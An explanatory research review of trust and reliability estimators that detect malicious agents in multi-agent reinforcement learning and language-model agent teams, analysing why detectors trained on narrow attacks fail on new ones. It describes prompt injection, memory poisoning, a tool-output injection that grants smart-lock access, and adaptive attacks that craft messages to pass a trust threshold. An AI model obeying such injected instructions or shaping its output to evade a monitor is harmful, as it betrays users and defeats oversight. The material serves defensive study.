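# Learned reliability estimators for detecting malicious agents, and why narrow attack training makes them fail

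## What is a reliability estimator, and what does it have to detect?

A reliability estimator is a trained model that scores how much an agent should trust a peer, or a single message from a peer. Engineers build these models for groups of machines that share a task and depend on one another's reports, such as robot teams, cooperating vehicles and groups of language-model agents (programs in which a language model reads messages, reasons and acts). *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu et al., 2024) describes a simple case. A robot searching for a target receives a message that the target is at coordinates (1,1) and that the robot should go there. The robot has already searched (1,1) and found nothing, so it can tell that the message is false without knowing who sent it or why.

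The case is easy because the robot has the one fact that contradicts the message. If the robot had not yet visited (1,1), a lie and an honest tip would have looked identical. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that judging reliability is hard in tasks where messages tend to carry information the receiver cannot get elsewhere.

### Agents, messages and malice

A cooperative system is a group of agents that work for a common reward. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and reward. At each step, every agent sees part of the world, sends a message, reads the messages it receives and picks an action. The joint action earns the team one reward, and training pushes the agents towards the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat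 less.

Agents send messages because each one sees only part of the world, which is called partial observation. Suppose five agents are hunting for prey that stays in one place on a ten-by-ten grid, and each agent sees only its immediate surroundings. They finish sooner if the one that finds the prey tells the others where it is. A message may be a short list of numbers or a paragraph of text.

A malicious agent is a member of the system that tries to damage the shared task through its actions or messages. In Xue and colleagues' formal version, it tries to minimise the same sum of rewards that the team tries to maximise. It works out the message it would honestly have sent, then sends (1 − ω) times that message plus ω times a harmful one. A small ω distorts the message slightly, and ω = 1 replaces it completely. The agent otherwise behaves as it did before, to avoid detection. *Online Security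 Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) also stresses that a compromised teammate goes on acting and appears to function, and notes that one such teammate can severely degrade a well-trained team.

Honest agents also send false messages. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the rules of the exchange but get things wrong through error or limited ability, from adversarial agents, which break the rules. Other agents cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. The difference still affects how a system should respond, because a faulty agent may correct itself after reading better answers, and a system that permanently expels it loses an agent it could have kept.

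*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses "Byzantine", an old term from distributed computing, for both malfunction and attack. In the survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a Byzantine attacker can send different false values to different neighbours, while a "malicious" one must send the same false value to all of them. The survey adds that usage does not seem to be standard across papers or fields. Two detectors for "Byzantine agents" may therefore be meant to detect quite different things.

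### Three things a score can be about

An estimator may score whether someone tampered with a message. The detector of Xue and colleagues learns partly from labels of this kind. An estimator may instead score whether the message is useful to the receiver. Yu and colleagues count a message as reliable if it favours the action the receiver would most probably take without interference. Or the estimator may score the sender, as *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does for groups of language-model agents. It turns each agent's reply into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts) and compares it with those of the agent's neighbours and of the whole group.

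These can come apart, as a few invented cases for the searching robot show.

| Case | Tampered with? | Useful to the receiver? | Sender malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker on the radio link changes an honest robot's report from (4,4) to (4,5); the receiver still heads the right way | yes | yes | no |
| An honest robot misreads its sensor and reports an empty square | no | no | no |
| A malicious robot reports a true location to earn trust | no | yes | yes |

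Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can label an altered message reliable and an untouched one unreliable. Such labels make sense for finishing the task but are useless for finding the malicious agent. A model trained on one kind of label and tested on another will make errors that have little to do with how well it learned.

A good argument for scoring senders comes from file-sharing networks. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina point out in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* that a malicious peer can produce a practically unlimited number of bad files, so identifying the peer is more effective than identifying the files one by one. The argument is weaker when the attacker is on the communication link, as in the top row of the table, because blocking the sender then cuts off an honest robot.

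### What the system does with the score

The mildest response is to weight the message by its score. In Yu and colleagues' system, the score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the message's influence on the choice of action, so a message with a score of 0.1 still counts a little. They preferred weighting to deletion because a receiver can never fully check a message that contains new information, and because any cut-off between reliable and unreliable is hard to place.

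Lee and colleagues' method drops some messages and weights the rest. Each agent uses its own language model to grade its neighbours' answers and its own from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, where F is a limit the designers set in advance. It then revises its answer using the remaining answers and their scores. The grader is a prompted general model with no special training on attacks. The receiving agent does the grading because a malicious agent can misreport its confidence, and in their tests the adversarial agent always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

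Xue and colleagues take the more ambitious approach of repairing suspicious messages, passing them to a second network that tries to restore what an honest sender would have sent. Yu and colleagues doubt that this is practical because a useful message contains information the receiver lacks, and if the attacker has replaced that information, there may be nothing left to restore it from.

The harshest response is to cut off the sender. *G-Safeguard* (2025), a detector for language-model agents, removes a flagged agent's outgoing links for the next round. The paper also mentions filtering the agent's output or alerting the user as alternatives. Exclusion can require many observations. In a hardware experiment in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), five legitimate robots faced nine malicious identities. The method excluded the compromised links in every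 trial, but it needed an average of about 40 trust observations per link to identify all the legitimate links. A false alarm also does more harm under exclusion than under weighting, because the team loses everything the honest member would have reported.

### Older reputation systems

Computer scientists built trust models to score software agents long before they trained models on examples of attacks. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes these earlier trust models as mainly statistical or rule-based, with categories of interaction that their designers had fixed in advance.

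In EigenTrust (2003), for example, a peer records after each download whether the file was good. Its raw score for another peer is the number of good files it received from that peer minus the number of bad ones, with negative results set to zero. It then divides each score by the total so that its scores sum to one. If peer A has had eight good files and two bad ones from B, and two good ones from C, the raw scores are 6 and 2 and the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The system combines everyone's shares, giving more weight to those from peers with high trust, and repeats this step until the values settle. A few peers known in advance to be honest receive a fixed portion of trust in every round, which stops a ring of malicious peers from gaining trust by rating one another highly. In a simulation with 40% malicious peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that about 87% of downloads were bad without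 the system and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from good peers, which passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

This rule doesn't depend on what an attack looks like, only on having enough past interactions and a judgment of how each one went. Its reliance on past behavior is also a limitation, because a peer with no history has no earned reputation, and a malicious peer can build one by behaving well. Kamvar and colleagues tested a strategy in which some malicious peers upload only authentic files and use the trust they gain to promote their partners.

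A learned estimator can score an unfamiliar agent's first message from its contents. It relies on patterns from its training examples, which is why it has trouble with new attacks.

Some recent systems fall between the two. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a language model counts events in a public transcript, and ordinary code converts the counts into trust scores with a fixed formula. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), the model itself judges which of four peers is most reliable from the record of past exchanges. On a hard set of science questions, two small models picked the right peer in 40% to 52.5% of cases, and several larger ones did so in more than 85%, compared with 25% by chance.

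### Kinds of attack and attacker

An attack type is a class of attacks produced by the same method. A thousand messages containing random noise from one distribution are a single attack type, even if the messages all differ. If 500 of them were replaced with prompt injections, there would be two types. Prompt injection plants instructions in the text that a language-model agent reads. Miao and colleagues also use memory poisoning, which puts false records into an agent's stored history, and tool exploitation, which misuses the external programs an agent can call.

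A held-out attack is an attack type that appears in the test but not in the training data. If a laboratory trains an estimator on 5,000 prompt injections and tests it on 500 cases of memory poisoning, memory poisoning is the held-out attack. Detectors can lose much of their accuracy on such tests.

Attackers differ in what they know, and Yu and colleagues consider the two extremes. An attacker with no knowledge of the agents sends random numbers, while one with full knowledge can compute which change to each number most reduces the receiver's chance of acting correctly. For illustration, if that chance would otherwise be 0.8, random numbers might lower it to 0.7 and the computed changes to 0.2. Xue and colleagues consider full knowledge too idealised for many real settings, but their attacker is still dangerous because it learns by trial and error, using the damage it does to the team's reward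 as feedback.

An adaptive attacker chooses its behaviour using knowledge of the estimator or feedback from it. Suppose a system flags any message with a trust score below 0.5. The attacker's first wording scores 0.3, so it tries forty others and sends the one that scores 0.6. Xue and colleagues warn that a defence can weaken quickly once malicious agents know about it and adjust.

### Measures

Suppose 10 of 100 agents are malicious, and an estimator flags 12 agents, 8 of them malicious. Its precision, the share of flagged agents that are malicious, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of malicious agents that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are. If only one agent in the hundred were malicious, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 15%. Test conditions can hide this dependence. Miao and colleagues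 place exactly three malicious agents in their main simulations, a number that an operator in the field would not know, and have each detector flag the three most suspicious agents, which makes precision and recall equal by construction.

AUC measures an estimator's performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that the estimator scores a random malicious agent as more suspicious than a random honest one. Ten malicious and ninety honest agents make 900 pairs, so if the malicious agent has the more suspicious score in 810 of them, AUC is 90%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and an estimator can do worse than that. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) reports a case from mobile-network management in which the one peer that had correctly recognised a storm also disagreed most with the group. Disagreement had an AUC of 0 as a sign of unreliability, while a score based on how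 precise and well-calibrated each peer's report was had an AUC of 100%. This is a single scenario with a handful of peers, but it shows that an unusual agent can be reliable. That matters for every anomaly detector, meaning a detector that learns only from honest behaviour and flags what departs from it.

A high AUC does not guarantee that a deployed system will catch anything. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) flags an agent when its trust score falls below a fixed threshold, which is the same for all attack types. A practical system needs some such rule. If honest agents score 0.8, senders of noise 0.1 and senders of prompt injections 0.6, AUC is 100% for both attacks, but a threshold of 0.5 gives 100% recall for noise and zero for prompt injection.

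Attack success rate is the share of agents or tasks that end in the outcome the attacker wanted, though each study defines it slightly differently. If 60 of 300 tasks end with the attacker's answer, the rate is 20%. It depends on the whole system as well as on the detector. In one set-up that Miao and colleagues tested, G-Safeguard ranked the malicious agents perfectly on an attack type it had trained on, but the attack success rate after three rounds of discussion was still 19%, down from 42% with no defence.

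All these numbers come from tests on attacks that somebody has already thought of and collected. A recall of 95% on random noise measures only how well the estimator detects random noise, while an operator mostly needs to know how well it will detect attacks that were in nobody's data. How well does a good score on known attacks predict performance on unknown ones?

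## How do reinforcement-learning agents learn to score each other's messages?

Yu and colleagues released their system, Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication (ADMAC), in December 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024. It is a good first case because readers can follow its calculations by hand and its estimator was trained on two kinds of attack, then tested on four others.

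Most earlier defences were what Yu and colleagues call passive. The agent treats every message equally and tries to pick an action that will be safe even if some messages are false. In an active defence, the receiver checks each message against what it already knows and reduces the influence of suspicious ones. This is difficult in ordinary communication networks because they combine all the messages in one non-linear calculation, so nobody can tell how much each message contributed. ADMAC therefore needs a special decision network as well as an estimator.

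### How a message changes the action

An ADMAC agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. It starts with a base preference for each action, which it computes from its hidden state, a list of numbers summarising what it has observed so far. For each incoming message, a second network combines the message with the agent's current observation and produces another set of preferences. The agent multiplies each message's preferences by that message's reliability weight and adds everything up:

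total preferences = base preferences + sum over messages of (weight × message preferences)

A softmax then turns the totals into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one and actions with higher totals are more likely.

In an invented example, an agent chooses between two actions, and the first is correct. Its base preferences are (0.2, 0), so without messages it slightly prefers the correct action. An honest message contributes (1, −1) and a false one contributes (−2, 2).

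| Weight of honest message | Weight of false message | Total preferences | Probability of the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.2, 0) | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | (−0.8, 1.0) | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, −0.7) | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (−0.7, 0.9) | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 |

With no defence, the agent favours the false message because it has twice as much influence on the agent's choice as the true one. A good estimator raises the probability of the right action to 0.83. An estimator that wrongly scores the false message 0.9, the same as the true one, leaves the agent almost as badly off as having no estimator. If the estimator gives every message a low score, the agent is roughly back to guessing, which in this case is much better than believing the false message.

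Yu and colleagues prove that, as intended, raising a message's weight always raises the probability of the action the message favours most and lowers that of the action it favours least. The probability of the most favoured action equals 1 divided by a sum with one term per action. Each term contains e raised to the weight times the gap between that action's preference and the favoured action's. These gaps are zero or negative, so the sum shrinks as the weight grows, and the probability rises.

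The result means that lowering the weight reliably reduces a message's influence, but it doesn't help anyone choose the right weight. The formula also doesn't limit the size of a message's preferences, so a false message that produced preferences of (−20, 20) would do as much damage at a weight of 0.1 as the one in the table does at full weight.

### What counts as a reliable message

Training the estimator requires messages labeled as reliable or unreliable. Yu and colleagues call a message reliable if it recommends the best action, which is the one the agent would most probably have chosen without interference. A message recommends an action if its preference for that action is above its average preference across all actions. Designers can apply this rule in a simulator because they do the tampering themselves and know the original messages.

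One of their test tasks shows why an honest message can fail the rule. Five agents search for food, each agent can collect only the food that carries its own number, and an agent that finds another agent's food broadcasts the coordinates. An honest message about agent 3's food may recommend nothing useful to agent 1, in which case labelling it unreliable does agent 1 no harm. Random noise can also pass the rule if it happens to recommend the best action. This need not be rare. If a random message produces preferences unrelated to the situation, about half the actions will usually lie above the average, and the message will be labelled "reliable" about half the time.

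With more than two actions, a message can also "recommend" the best action while making the receiver less likely to choose it. Suppose A is the best of three actions, the receiver's other evidence gives preferences of (1, 0, 0), and a tampered message adds (1, 3, −4). The message's preference for A is above its average of 0, so it counts as recommending A and gets the label "reliable". An estimator that had learned the labels perfectly would therefore accept it. But at full weight the message cuts the probability of A from 0.58 to 0.27, because it adds more to the preference for the second action than to the preference for A.

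### How the estimator learns

The estimator is a small neural network with two hidden layers. It receives the agent's hidden state, its current observation and one message, and returns two numbers that sum to one, the first of which is the weight. All the agents in a task share one estimator.

Training has three stages. The agents first learn to do the task and to communicate, with no attacks and every message's weight fixed at 1. The designers then run the trained agents, replace some of the messages, and record each message with its label and what the receiver knew at the time. The agents never act on the altered messages, because the designers need the resulting decisions only for labelling. In the last stage, the estimator learns to predict the labels from about 300,000 recorded samples.

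It does so by minimising a cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for a model that outputs probabilities. With y = 0 for a reliable message and y = 1 for an unreliable one, the loss is

L = −sum over samples of [ (1 − y) · log(weight) + y · log(1 − weight) ]

A reliable message given a weight of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while the same message given a weight of 0.1 adds 2.30. The loss does not include a message's effect on the task, so the same error in weight adds the same amount whether the message would have ruined the task or changed nothing.

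The training data contain two attacks. In the random attack, every component of the message is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the range of honest messages. In the gradient attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the agents. It uses the gradient to find the direction of change that most reduces the probability of the best action, then moves the message one step in that direction.

Yu and colleagues give two accounts of how many messages they replaced. According to the main text, they replaced a third with random messages and another third with gradient attacks, leaving a third untouched. The settings in the appendix imply that they replaced half of the messages, a quarter with each attack. This is probably a writing error, but the mix affects what the estimator learns. Under the simplifying assumption that the labels record only whether a message was tampered with, the weight that minimises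 the loss for a message whose content gives no clue is the honest share of the training data. That share is 0.33 by the first account and 0.5 by the second. At least 70% of the messages in the tests were honest, so either mix would have biased the estimator towards weights that were too low for the test conditions.

### What the estimator has to go on

To predict a label correctly, the estimator has to work out which action would be best without interference and whether the message recommends that action. It has the information to tell what the message recommends, because a message's preferences depend only on the message and the observation. Working out the best action is harder, since it may depend on what the other agents honestly reported, and the estimator sees one message at a time.

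The receiver can sometimes use its own history to judge a message. The robot that has already searched (1,1) can reject a message sending it there, however the attacker produced it. An estimator that had learned this kind of checking should cope well with new attacks. When the receiver's history doesn't help, the only clue left is whether the message looks like the altered ones in the training data, and that clue is tied to the two attacks that produced them.

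Yu and colleagues ran no experiment to separate these two sources of accuracy, so it is unclear how much each contributed to ADMAC's success. They acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust where messages carry unique information, which suggests that the first source matters a good deal. They hope to let agents draw on a wider range of information sources.

The estimator also lacks some evidence that a person would use. The hidden state summarises the receiver's observations but not past messages, so the estimator has no record of whether a sender has misled the agent before. It also can't detect when four agents report one location and a fifth reports another.

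### How well it worked

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three simulated tasks with five agents each, and measured how many time steps the team needed to finish. In Food Collector, the task with the numbered food, the agents see only a short distance and use a message format fixed in advance. In Predator Prey, they hunt for a stationary prey on a ten-by-ten grid and develop their own message code during training. They also develop their own code in Treasure Hunt, where each agent has the location of its own treasure but can't collect it, so it has to send the location to the others, who can't see the treasure.

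Yu and colleagues compared their system with three others. The first, TARMAC, has no defence and weights messages using attention (a learned way of deciding how much each input matters). The second was exposed to attacks during training. The third, AME, acts on the consensus of many random subsets of the messages. They altered each message with a probability of up to 0.3, trained five copies of each system from different random starts, and ran 500 episodes per setting.

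ADMAC performed best overall. The system trained under attack finished faster than TARMAC when attacks were strong, but slightly slower when there were none. AME resisted attacks to a degree but did badly without them, because a consensus tends to discard information that only one agent has. In Predator Prey, ADMAC beat TARMAC even with no attack, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the decision network rather than the estimator.

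To find out what the estimator contributed, they compared four setups with 30% of the messages under attack: TARMAC, ADMAC's decision network alone, the same network with the estimator, and the network with an ideal estimator that always gets the label right. The decision network alone provided a little robustness in some cases. Adding the estimator helped considerably, especially against attacks optimised to do damage. The ideal estimator did best, which is good evidence for the labelling rule. Cases like the three-action example above were evidently too rare to undermine the rule.

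Yu and colleagues also report how well the real estimator classified messages.

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Food Collector | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator Prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Treasure Hunt | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The estimator's figures are lowest in Treasure Hunt, where only the sender has the information the receiver needs. This fits the limitation the paper describes, although three tasks that differ in many ways can't prove it. The paper also reports that ADMAC came closer to its ideal version when the estimator classified better. But communication mattered most in Treasure Hunt, so even an equally accurate estimator might have left a larger gap there.

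The figures are harder to interpret than they look, because Yu and colleagues do not state whether recall refers to reliable or unreliable messages. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 messages in Treasure Hunt are unreliable. If recall refers to those, the estimator catches 237 and lets 63 through, or 21%. If it refers to the 700 reliable messages, the estimator accepts 553 of them, and a precision of 0.76 means that it accepts about 175 unreliable ones as well. That is 58% of all the bad messages. (In practice ADMAC weights messages and doesn't accept or reject them, which softens the damage in both cases.)

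There is also only one pair of figures per task, with no indication of whether it covers the training attacks, the test attacks or a mixture. The figures therefore don't show how far the estimator's accuracy fell on new attacks, and readers have to rely on how quickly the teams finished.

### How new were the test attacks?

Yu and colleagues write that ADMAC "DOES NOT have prior information" about the attacks in the evaluation. They concede that some of these attacks may share an objective with the gradient attack used in training, but argue that the messages come from different distributions because the attacker calculates them differently.

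| Attack | Used in | How the attacker makes the message | Aims to make the best action less likely? | Uses gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random message | training | draws every component uniformly from −1 to 1 | no | no |
| Gradient step | training | moves the honest message one step in the most harmful direction | yes | yes |
| Gaussian noise | test | adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 | no | no |
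| Monte Carlo | test | generates ten random messages and sends the most harmful | yes | no |
| Fast gradient sign | test | moves every component by 1, up or down, whichever does harm | yes | yes |
| Projected gradient descent | test | makes five such moves of 0.3 and recalculates the gradient each time | yes | yes |

All four test attacks count as held-out, but most of them closely resemble attacks in the training data. The fast gradient sign method uses the same gradient as the gradient-based training attack but keeps only the sign of each component. If the gradient for a two-component message is (3, 1), the training attack moves the message along (0.95, 0.32) and the sign method moves it along (1, 1). These directions are 27 degrees apart, whereas two unrelated directions in a long message would typically be close to 90 degrees apart. Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step. The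 Monte Carlo attack picks the worst of ten random messages. If it draws them from the same range as in training, the random training attack could have produced any message it sends.

Gaussian noise is arguably the most different attack, since it uses neither the objective nor the gradient, but it was also the weakest. The chart scales give a rough idea of the gap. For Treasure Hunt, they run to about 24 time steps under Gaussian noise and about 55 under the sign method. A good result against noise that hardly hurts an undefended team is weak evidence of transfer.

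Some test messages may also have been easy to spot because their values were out of range. Honest messages stay between −1 and 1, but the formulas for the test attacks, as written, don't keep altered components within this range, so an honest 0.5 could become 1.5. If the experiments worked this way, a simple range check would have caught many of the strongest attacks.

Yu and colleagues repeated the optimised attacks with a second objective, to change the agents' whole set of action probabilities as much as possible. They report that ADMAC again held up very well. This test is more independent than the main one, though an attacker who changes the probabilities a lot will usually make the best action less likely too.

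Both objectives have another weakness as measures of harm. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) point out in *Finding the Weakest Link* that an attack that only makes the best action less likely may lead the agent to choose another action with a similar outcome. In Food Collector, where agents can move in eight directions, the second-best direction may lead to the food almost as quickly. The paper proposes attacks that aim for the action the agent considers worst, or that give more weight to worse actions. It would be interesting to test ADMAC against them.

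The biggest open question is whether any test attack was designed to account for the estimator. The training attacks can't have been, because the attacker created them before the estimator existed. At test time, an attacker with full knowledge could calculate the gradient through the whole system, including the weight, to find messages that are both harmful and credible. In the two-action example, the false message produced preferences of (−2, 2) and got a weight of 0.1. If a milder message produced (−1, 1) and got a weight of 0.8, the probability of the right action would be 0.60, compared with 0.83 under the stronger message. An attacker who ignored the estimator would never choose the milder message, because it would do less harm to an undefended agent.

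Yu and colleagues do not say which calculation they used. If the attacks went through the estimator, their results are much more impressive than they appear. If not, the experiments test ADMAC against an attacker who knows everything about the agents except that they have a defence. I would not rely on the more favourable reading.

### What later work has made of it

Later researchers have cited ADMAC more often than they have tested it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) presents ADMAC's combination of estimator and decision network as a defence for messages between language-model agents, but offers no experiment. Applying it to these agents is a large step, because ADMAC adds up preferences over a short, fixed list of actions, and an agent that writes free text has no such list. ADMAC's developers, Yu and colleagues, leave even continuous actions, such as steering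 angles, to future work.

Other groups have tried to make scoring less necessary. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that defences that process suspicious messages, such as Xue and colleagues' detect-and-repair method, leave the agents' communication habits unchanged. In one system they examined, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. They train an adversary to block the most important channels, then retrain the agents to work without them. This protects a team against losing messages, but the team can still receive false ones.

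Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, complain that robust communication methods typically add stages and require more resources to train and deploy. They redesign the message format so that a message's meaning survives noise. This helps when an attacker distorts an honest message, but an attacker who can write a complete false message in the new format would presumably benefit from its clarity as much as an honest sender. Neither group included ADMAC in its comparisons.

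*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026), the closest later work, scores agents instead of messages. It studied simulated traffic lights that learn which neighbours to exchange information with. Some lights were compromised so that they stayed on one phase, received inverted queue lengths or noisy sensor readings, or worked together to favour the same phase. The detector uses evidence from each light's behaviour and communication. For behaviour, it sorts traffic conditions into eight groups and records how each light moves between combinations of condition and action, so a light stuck on one phase leaves a very simple record. For communication, it measures how far the light's learned links to its neighbours depart from a sparse default. Isolation Forest, an algorithm that needs no labelled attacks, then ranks the lights by how easily random splits of the data separate each one from the rest.

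The table gives the average AUC over tests in which 10%, 20% and 30% of the lights were compromised.

| Lights | Evidence | Inverted queues | Sensor noise | Fixed phase | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | behaviour | 58.9% | 54.1% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| 25 | communication | 71.9% | 53.8% | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| 25 | both | 63.6% | 48.8% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| 100 | behaviour | 50.3% | 52.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
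| 100 | communication | 33.1% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 34.1% |
| 100 | both | 57.1% | 54.1% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

On the small grid, communication was the best evidence for detecting inverted queues, but it was far worse than chance against a fixed phase, where it made compromised lights look more trustworthy than honest ones. On the large grid, communication was worse than chance against every attack. Behaviour became very informative there, but only for the two attacks that directly control what a light does. Narrow attack training can't explain this pattern, because the detector had no attack training. The attacks leave different traces, and a detector has to measure the ones left by the attack it faces.

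Murimi also tried cutting the communication links of flagged lights. This failed to meet the success criteria set in advance across all conditions, and in one test with sensor noise it did statistically significant harm. Detection of sensor noise was close to chance, so many of the lights that lost their links were probably honest.

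## Do detectors for language-model agents recognise attacks they were not trained on?

Language-model agents write to each other in text, so a detector for them has to judge text. *G-Safeguard*, from February 2025, is the best-studied example, because at least two other groups have since compared it with their own detectors. Its developers tested it on new language models and larger networks, and it mostly kept working. But when one of the other groups tested it on a kind of attack missing from its training data, it lost most of its advantage over chance.

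### How G-Safeguard scores an agent

G-Safeguard treats the agents as points in a graph, with a link wherever one agent sends messages to another. At the end of each round of discussion, an off-the-shelf text model computes an embedding for each agent from its replies so far, and one for each link from the messages sent along it so far.

A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers in several steps. At each step, it combines the agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it and with the embeddings of the links between them. After two steps, an agent's numbers also depend on what its neighbours' neighbours wrote. This context helps because a single reply, such as "the answer is B", contains little evidence on its own. If four neighbours with the same question have all answered C, the network can learn to use the disagreement as a clue.

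A final calculation reduces each agent's numbers to one score, and a sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the agent is malicious, so a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The system then cuts the flagged agents' outgoing links, so they can still read messages but not send them.

Like ADMAC's estimator, the detector learns by minimising a cross-entropy loss, here on labels that mark the attacked agents. Its developers generated the training conversations with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in networks with 20% to 100% of the possible links.

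The meaning of the labels is less clear after the first round. *G-Safeguard* describes the set of attacked agents as growing while false claims spread. If the labels follow that description, an honest agent that believes a false claim counts as attacked, and the detector learns to cut it off too. Cutting off such agents may be a sensible way to stop the spread, but training on these labels would make the detector worse at identifying the agents that started it.

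### Three ways to compromise an agent

G-Safeguard's tests used simple prompt injections that gave some agents the role of spreading misinformation about a question. The questions came from the standard collections CSQA (common sense), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

In a tool attack, the attacker plants instructions in the output of a program that the agent uses. In an example from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent for the latest note about a budget, and the note contains an instruction to give somebody else permanent access to the user's smart lock.

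In a memory attack, the agent keeps its normal instructions but reasons from false records in its history or in a database it consults, and passes on its conclusions.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning can have the same visible effect of making an agent argue for a wrong answer, so it would be reasonable to expect a detector trained on one to recognise the other.

### New models and larger networks

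G-Safeguard was trained on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and tested on agents built from five models, all released in 2024. The experiments used four network shapes: a chain, where each agent writes to the next; a tree, where messages pass along branches; a star, where one central agent connects all the others; and a random network, which has no fixed pattern.

The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds, without and with the detector, averaged over the four shapes. The prompt injections use CSQA questions. A few of the reductions printed in the paper don't match the rates beside them (a fall from 18.13% to 9.95% appears as 33.58 points), so these averages are calculated from the rates.

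| Model behind the agents | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (used in training) | 49% → 29% | 38% → 4% | 16% → 10% |
| GPT-4o | 38% → 25% | 10% → 3% | 19% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% → 36% | 69% → 55% | 45% → 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48% → 29% | 20% → 27% | 44% → 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% → 30% | 52% → 36% | 36% → 14% |

On prompt injection, G-Safeguard helped agents built from other models about as much as those built from GPT-4o-mini, and it helped the DeepSeek agents considerably more. The rates with the detector look high because they include every agent that behaves maliciously or answers incorrectly, even honest agents that get a question wrong. The rate on these questions was already between 19% and 34% before any discussion, and G-Safeguard mostly stopped it from rising.

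The detector transferred less well to tool attacks. It almost eliminated successful attacks among GPT-4o-mini agents but prevented only about a fifth of them among Llama agents. Among Claude agents, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four network shapes. A detector that missed the attackers and cut off honest agents would produce this pattern, though the published rates aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

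The developers also trained a version on groups of eight agents and ran it on groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. This is possible because a graph neural network applies the same calculation to every agent, however many there are. With 20 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 26% without the detector and zero with it. In the hardest case, with 65 agents, the detector reduced the rate from 51% to 12%. In another test, where agents played different professional roles, it identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy.

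These results are useful to an operator who plans to change the language model or add agents. But none of the main experiments trains the detector on one kind of attack and tests it on another.

### From prompt injection to memory attacks

Miao and colleagues, who developed the rival detector BlindGuard, trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and then tested it against memory attacks on CSQA questions, with agents built from GPT-4o-mini. The table compares the results with those from their main experiments, where G-Safeguard was tested on the same memory attacks after training that apparently included them.

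| Network | AUC, known attack | AUC, trained on prompt injection | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.67% | 59.56% | 35.11 |
| Tree | 93.78% | 60.44% | 33.34 |
| Star | 96.44% | 64.00% | 32.44 |
| Random | 95.56% | 60.44% | 35.12 |

The detector lost roughly three-quarters of its advantage over chance in every network except the star, where it lost about 70%.

Other figures in the paper help convert the drop into a number of agents. The accuracies that Miao and colleagues report for attack-free runs are all multiples of 1/60, and the attack success rates on CSQA are multiples of 1/300. Both fit a test of 60 questions with three malicious agents and five honest ones. Every AUC in the table also fits a simplified calculation based only on which three agents the detector flagged. This calculation averages the share of malicious agents that were flagged and the share of honest agents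 that were not.

On this reading, the detector trained on the same attack it was tested on caught 168 of the 180 malicious agents in the chain network. The detector trained on prompt injection caught 89. Picking three of the eight agents at random each time would have caught about 67. In the other networks, the detector trained on prompt injection caught between 91 and 99. It had evidently learned something that helped it detect an unfamiliar attack, but not enough for an operator to rely on it.

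The attack success rates fell less dramatically.

| Network | No defence | Detector, known attack | Detector trained on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26.67% | 7.67% | 19.00% |
| Tree | 21.33% | 6.67% | 16.70% |
| Star | 27.00% | 1.67% | 10.67% |
| Random | 24.00% | 5.00% | 13.33% |

The poorly trained detector still did better than no defence, and in the star network it prevented more than half of the successful attacks. Silencing any three of the eight agents would probably have provided part of this benefit. Choosing them at random would remove more than a third of the attackers on average, though it would also silence honest agents. A moderate attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector has recognised the attacks.

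### How much the test can bear

Miao and colleagues never explicitly state what they trained G-Safeguard on in their main experiments. They describe it as an upper bound because it learns from labelled attacked agents, which implies that it had seen the attack it was tested on. The results support this, since the two tests use the same attack, questions and networks, and their results could hardly differ so much if the training data had also been the same. But the better detector may have learned from all three kinds of attack together. It would then have had more examples as well as more relevant ones, and some of the drop could come from the other detector's smaller training set.

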